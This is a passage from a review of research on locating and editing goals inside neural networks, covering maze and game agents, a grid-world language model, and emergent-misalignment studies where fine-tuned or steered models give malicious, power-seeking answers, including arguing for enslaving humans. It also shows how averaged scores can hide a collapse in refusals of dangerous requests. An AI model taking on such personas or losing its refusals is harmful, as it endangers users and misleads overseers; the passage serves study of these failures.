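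Bhalla and colleagues also compared editing activations with putting an instruction in the prompt. The edits often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better overall. An instruction with the same effect on the target is also a useful control because some side effects may come from the new behaviour itself, however it is produced. For example, a model that gives shorter answers may seem less expert. If the instruction causes the same side effect, there is less reason to attribute it to the edit.

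Dose curves matter because side effects may grow faster than the target effect. Suppose that at strength λ an edit improves the target by 0.2λ and worsens something else by 0.02λ². The benefit is ten times the damage at λ = 1, but only 2.5 times the damage at λ = 4. A researcher who tested two identical edits, one at each strength, would conclude that the first was far more specific. In Ong and colleagues' data, most effects were roughly linear in strength, but only within the range of strengths that left the text intact.

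### How averages hide a damaged safeguard

Entanglement gives large changes more weight, but it is still an average. If an edit lowers one of 16 scores by 0.20 and leaves the other 15 unchanged, entanglement is √(0.04/16) = 0.05. An edit that changes all 16 scores by 0.05 also has an entanglement of 0.05. If the score that fell by 0.20 measures refusals of dangerous requests, the first edit may be unacceptable and the second tolerable.

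The score on a single dataset can also hide damage, because it is an average over prompts. Suppose a model used to refuse ten dangerous requests and ten harmless ones, and an edit makes it answer all twenty, the harmless ones correctly. It loses ten correct responses and gains ten, so its accuracy doesn't change and the squared change is 0.

The problem is worst for rare inputs. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and an edit raises the model's success rate on ordinary requests from 80% to 81% but lowers its refusal rate on dangerous ones from 99% to 49%. The overall score rises from about 80.0% to 81.0%, although the model now complies with about half of the dangerous requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one dangerous request, far too few to reveal the change.

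COAST can make this worse if its reference text contains few dangerous requests. In the earlier example, suppose the third coordinate carries a warning signal that is large only on such requests. COAST would then give changes to that coordinate little weight, because the signal is small on ordinary text. It changes the coordinate by about 0.27, while Slerp changes it by 0.12, so the edit meant to be gentler does more damage to the safeguard. Nguyen and colleagues let users give chosen directions extra weight, but this protects only the safeguards that someone has already located.

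An editor can guard against a misleading average by setting a separate limit for each safeguard before testing. The limit might be three extra failures on 1,000 dangerous requests of each important kind. An edit that exceeds any limit fails, however low its entanglement.

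## How far published attempts to change goals meet these tests

Researchers have looked for goals, or something close to them, in an agent that runs mazes, an agent that plays a survival game, a language model that navigates grids, and language models that turned malicious after fine-tuning. None of these studies ran all the tests described so far, and the missing tests vary by study.

### A maze agent with a movable target

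Besides the coin-run agent, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what determines which it does, and whether they could control this behavior from inside the agent's network of 3.5 million weights.

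The agent has to choose between the cheese and the corner at the square where the routes to them split. Three distances predicted its choice in 82.4% of mazes, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%. One was the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps. If the agent planned an efficient route, only the number of steps would matter, so this looks more like attraction to nearby cheese.

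A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and picked out 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then performed an interchange intervention, replacing the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. If the channels hold only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have no effect.

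In 200 mazes, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice partly through the cheese's location, but they also carry something else. The 40% counts any change of move, whether or not the new cheese location required it, and some new locations require no change, so it is not an interchange intervention accuracy.

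A control experiment gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the agent's action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese locations were random and by 0.88% when the locations matched. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the selected channels were sensitive to the cheese's location, but about 70% of their effect remained when the location was unchanged.

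To move the agent's target, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the point on the grid that corresponded to the place where they wanted the agent to go. In several mazes the agent walked there and ignored the real cheese. They measured control with a score based on the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the n moves on the shortest path to the target:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

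On 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all target squares when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The score is an average probability per step, not a success rate. For a target ten steps away, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of walking straight there (0.647¹⁰), and 0.695 means 2.6%. The agent may also arrive after a detour, which the score does not count. Mini and colleagues don't report how often it arrived by any route.

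The edit made every part of the maze easier to target, but it worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, even though the experimenters had removed the cheese from the edited runs so that it could not compete with the false target. Other parts of the network must therefore track the cheese too. Learned directions can have inflated effects, but the comparison gives some protection against this because the edits had less effect than a real change in the input.

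It is less clear that the edit changed a goal. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes the agent behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Mini and colleagues conclude that subtraction probably stops the agent from seeing cheese at that location. If so, the edit changed the agent's beliefs about the maze but not its goal of reaching cheese. The edit to channel 55 may also have left that goal unchanged and made the agent look for cheese in the wrong place.

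If an edit changed the agent's goal, the agent would still register the cheese but go somewhere else. A second vector came closer to this, because adding it made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner. But Mini and colleagues computed that vector by comparing the maze with a version in which a path led further into the corner, so it too may have changed what the agent perceives. Both vectors also worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. If a vector controlled how much the agent wants something, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects, unless that desire is already at its maximum or minimum.

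### The Craftax agent

Craftax is a two-dimensional game, similar to Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. *Searching for Goals*, a researcher's blog post, describes a search for goals in a transformer that had learned to play Craftax and has about 5 million weights. The game rewards many achievements, so an agent that plans might store its current goal in its activations, where an experimenter could replace it with another.

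The author trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or make, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation of the game. Steering along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals. The author concludes from these results that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

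The probe results alone do not support that conclusion. A network computes its activations from what it observes, so a probe on activations can outperform a probe on the observation only where the network has made information easier to read or has retained it from earlier. If the observation makes the next achievement obvious, both probes will do well whether or not the network stores and uses a goal. The comparison is still a useful control, because it shows that the probes' accuracy was no evidence of a goal. The failure of steering is more relevant, but the experiments on truthfulness and sentiment showed that the best direction for reading a property can be a poor one for changing it.

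Changing weights worked much better. The author fine-tuned the agent for 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and penalized large changes to the weights. The author then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent and left the rest unchanged. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1% of the total, was enough for the edited agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fine-tuned one. When the author copied the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

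Even so, the author doubts that these grafts redirected a planner and suggests that they strengthened reflexes. On this reading, the agent chooses its actions by something like

preference for an action = w₁ × (pull towards a nearby cow) + w₂ × (pull towards nearby coal) + …

and the graft raises w₁. The agent then hunts cows, although no part of it stores "the current goal". In a planner, by contrast, one search procedure would take the goal as an input, and changing that input would redirect everything the agent can do. The difference matters to an editor because reflexes allow only goals for which the agent already has a pull. All the rewards in the experiment were for things that are useful in the ordinary game, so the results fit both readings, and the author calls them inconclusive. A reward for something that requires an unfamiliar series of steps would separate them better.

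The post does not compare the grafts with copies of equally many randomly chosen weights, or report how well the grafted agents still played the ordinary game. A more basic limit is that the weights that changed most show only where fine-tuning added the new behaviour. As with the facts that Hase and colleagues edited, the old behaviour may have come from elsewhere in the network.

### A language model on a grid

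Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. In the prompt, they gave the model a text grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal square, choosing one move at a time. The goal was therefore an instructed one, not one the model had picked up unnoticed in training.

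Much of the information the model needed could be decoded from its activations just before it began its written reasoning. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Even on 15 × 15 grids, the probe's top prediction for the goal's position was less than two steps off on average. Another probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

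Random guessing is easy to beat because paths often continue in the same direction for several steps. A probe that computes the route from the map could also predict moves that the model has not yet planned. Arghal and colleagues guarded against this by trying probes of different sizes. If the probe were computing the route, the largest should have consistently performed best, and it did not. They did not run the control from the Craftax study, which would have meant training the same probe on the grid itself.

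They also compared the model's moves with the map that the probe decoded. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that the model often pursued its goal competently but with an inaccurate picture of the grid. This is plausible but unproven, because two of the four moves often lead towards the goal in an open grid, so many mistakes would also count as correct on a map with random errors. Overall, the decoded map explained the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did (82.5% against 86.9%).

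Arghal and colleagues ran a small patching experiment on 7 × 7 grids. They made a second version of a grid by relocating either the goal or the agent so that the correct move changed, then copied the model's activations from one version to the other. They patched activations at the tokens for the whole grid, at the tokens for the changed squares only, or at the tokens just before or after the reasoning.

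| What they copied | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer (7, 15 or 23) | The move changed in 0 of 456 runs |
| All layers at once | The move changed, if they patched the grid or the token just before the answer |
| A control in which the correct move was the same in both grids | The move stayed the same in 144 of 144 runs |

Copying the activations at every layer for the grid's tokens amounts to giving the model a different grid, and doing so for the last token before the answer is close to pasting in the answer, so these successes are weak evidence of where the model stores its goal. The failures are also ambiguous, because later tokens can attend to the grid at every layer, and a patch at one layer leaves the old grid available at the others. Once the model has written out its reasoning, that text may also determine the next move regardless of a patch at one layer.

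Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across layers, and they leave the causal question open. Their evidence supports the claim that the goal's position and some of the upcoming moves can be decoded, but they do not identify a state that someone could edit to give the model another goal.

The study's most interesting candidate for a learned goal is the model's tendency to move towards keys even when they are useless, which nobody probed or patched. In some grids, the researchers placed a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Finding a direction that controlled this tendency without affecting the model's ability to reach the goal square would be much closer to editing a learned goal.

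### Emergent misalignment and the persona behind it

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers to programming requests, where the answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some answers argued for enslaving humans. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions many times each. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but at least about 50 for coherence.

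OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the feature best able to steer the original model towards misalignment responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that tell the model to play a different character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. On their account, fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model had already learned to imitate.

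Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested this account on Qwen2.5 models in July 2026. They defined the persona direction as the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. To test whether the direction is enough to cause misalignment, they added it to a different model that shared only its early training with the source model. This model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% with random directions. The difference held in three training runs, but a fourth produced too few misaligned answers to compute a direction. The direction can therefore cause misalignment, but over 97% of the answers did not count as misaligned, and adding the direction more strongly made the text incoherent.

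Their removal test used a model that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, because it misbehaved often enough for a drop to show.

| What they ablated | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4% |
| The model's own persona direction, in the layers where this worked best | 9.8% |
| The same direction in all layers | 3.1%, with less coherent text |
| A random direction | About 22% |
| The persona direction from a model trained on insecure code | No comparable drop |

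The random control rules out general disruption as the explanation for the fall to 9.8%. This is the best evidence in any of the four cases that a behaviour depends on a located direction. However, almost half of the misaligned answers remained. Self-repair may be the reason, or a single direction may not cover the whole persona. Drake and Eberstadt found support for the second explanation. After they corrected for the directions in which activations vary most anyway, the persona directions from code, medical, financial and sports data had cosines with one another of only 0.03 to 0.27. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise between runs does not explain the low cosines across datasets.

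Another of their experiments suggests that the effect of steering may not persist. They fine-tuned a smaller model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while steering in random directions left the rate at 15.5 to 19.4%. A likely reason is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose a reading of 1 along the persona direction best fits the training data, and steering subtracts 2. Training then adjusts the weights to produce 3, so the reading is 3 once the steering stops.

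Removing the direction during training helped with insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when the researchers removed a random direction. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast with medical advice to the data. They say the persona is a convenient shortcut for learning to write insecure code, but part of a more widely spread solution for medical advice. The experiments also differed in model size and method, so the data may not be the whole explanation. With code, the researchers projected the direction out, which removes the whole component along it, however large. With medical advice, they subtracted a fixed amount, which the weights can offset by adding more along the direction.

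### Steering with single features

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects in a study of four open models. Steering one feature, labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on harmful data had produced misaligned answers at most 35% of the time. Steering the most effective feature in each of the other three models produced rates between 16% and 35%.

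These are the best results from about 30 hand-picked features per model, each tested at several strengths, and only a fifth of the features induced misalignment. Chance does not explain them, because features drawn at random from the same pool almost never induced misalignment in the three models where the researchers tested this. But when a feature produces more misalignment than fine-tuning did, that amount cannot measure the feature's contribution in the fine-tuned model. As with an inflated patch, it shows how much misalignment a strong enough intervention can produce.

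The features that reduced misalignment were often different from those that induced it. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, the feature that best induced misalignment failed to suppress it across all three kinds of harmful training data. Raising other features worked well. In the Gemma 2 model trained on medical data, turning up a feature for "polite uncertainty markers" cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. But a lack of polite hedging probably wasn't what made the model malicious. The steering may only have changed the model's manner of speaking, so these results are not evidence of necessity in the way that an ablation is.

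Vetter and colleagues chose their candidates from features that were more or less active after harmful fine-tuning, and found that the size of this shift did not predict how well a feature steered. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, an OpenAI report, offer a better way to choose. They sampled 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information, each pair with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For each feature they estimated how much it had contributed to an answer:

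contribution ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. The formula approximates the effect of setting the feature to its average. A feature scores high only if the answer is sensitive to it and it is unusually active. The gradient ranking in the truth-probe study did not require unusual activity.

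They ranked features by the difference between their contributions to the misaligned and the aligned answers. The top 100 included more features that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activity differed most between a misaligned and an aligned model. This is good evidence for the ranking method, but because the final test was again steering, it does not show how much of the misalignment depends on any one feature.

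### Whether a persona is a goal

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes its feature as a simulated character with consistent traits, which is broader than a goal. But a character can have goals, and Vetter and colleagues note that most of the features that induced misalignment produced answers about gaining power and control. A model that imitates a power-seeking character might well seek power given the chance.

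The experiments don't test whether the steered model has a goal as Sen Sharma and colleagues define it. They score single answers to open questions, and a model that writes "all should worship me" has not done anything to bring that about. Evidence of a goal would come from tasks with several steps, in which the steered model kept working towards the same outcome after the experimenter blocked its usual route.

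The limited evidence points to a disposition. On the same prompt, three Gemma 2 features made the model misbehave in different ways, with megalomania, strict rules about gender, or calls for mass mobilization. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found, conversely, that a single feature was the strongest driver of both broad misalignment and telling users that their unreasonable beliefs were right. They call it the "provocative" feature because text that activates it tends to be heated political argument and steering with it makes answers inflammatory. A tendency to exaggerate could produce both behaviours without a common aim.

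For many purposes this distinction doesn't matter, since a developer would be glad to remove a malicious disposition. It matters for safety assurance, because making a model less inclined to sound like a villain gives little assurance that it won't politely pursue a harmful outcome. The persona studies also checked few side effects. They tracked coherence and, in some experiments, coding skill, but nothing as broad as the measurements behind entanglement scores.

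The table sets the four cases against the tests. "Partly" means that a test gave a positive result with an important gap.

| Test | Maze agent | Craftax agent | Grid-world agent | Misalignment personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it decodable, beyond what a simple baseline achieves? | Not run as a probe test; researchers chose the channels by eye | Failed; probes on the raw observation did as well | Partly; the goal's position was decodable, but plans had only a weak baseline | Partly; features shifted after harmful training, but the size of the shift did not predict their effect |
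| Does changing it change behaviour as predicted? | Partly; the agent often went to the new place | Failed for activations, passed for weights | Failed for single layers; copying all layers is uninformative | Passed, weakly for the transplant and strongly for steering |
| Do random changes of the same kind do less? | Partly; random channels did not respond to the cheese's location | Not run | Not run; a separate check found no unwanted changes of move | Passed |
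| Does removing it stop the behaviour? | Partly; the agent may only stop seeing the cheese | Not run | Not run | Partly; misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8% |
| Does the change survive further training? | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run; steering away during training made matters worse |
| Does other behaviour stay the same? | Not run | Not run, apart from combining two rewards | Not run | Partly; mostly coherence |
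| Does the system competently pursue a different outcome? | Partly; a new place, but perhaps still in search of cheese | Partly; new rewards, but perhaps through old habits | Not run | Not run |
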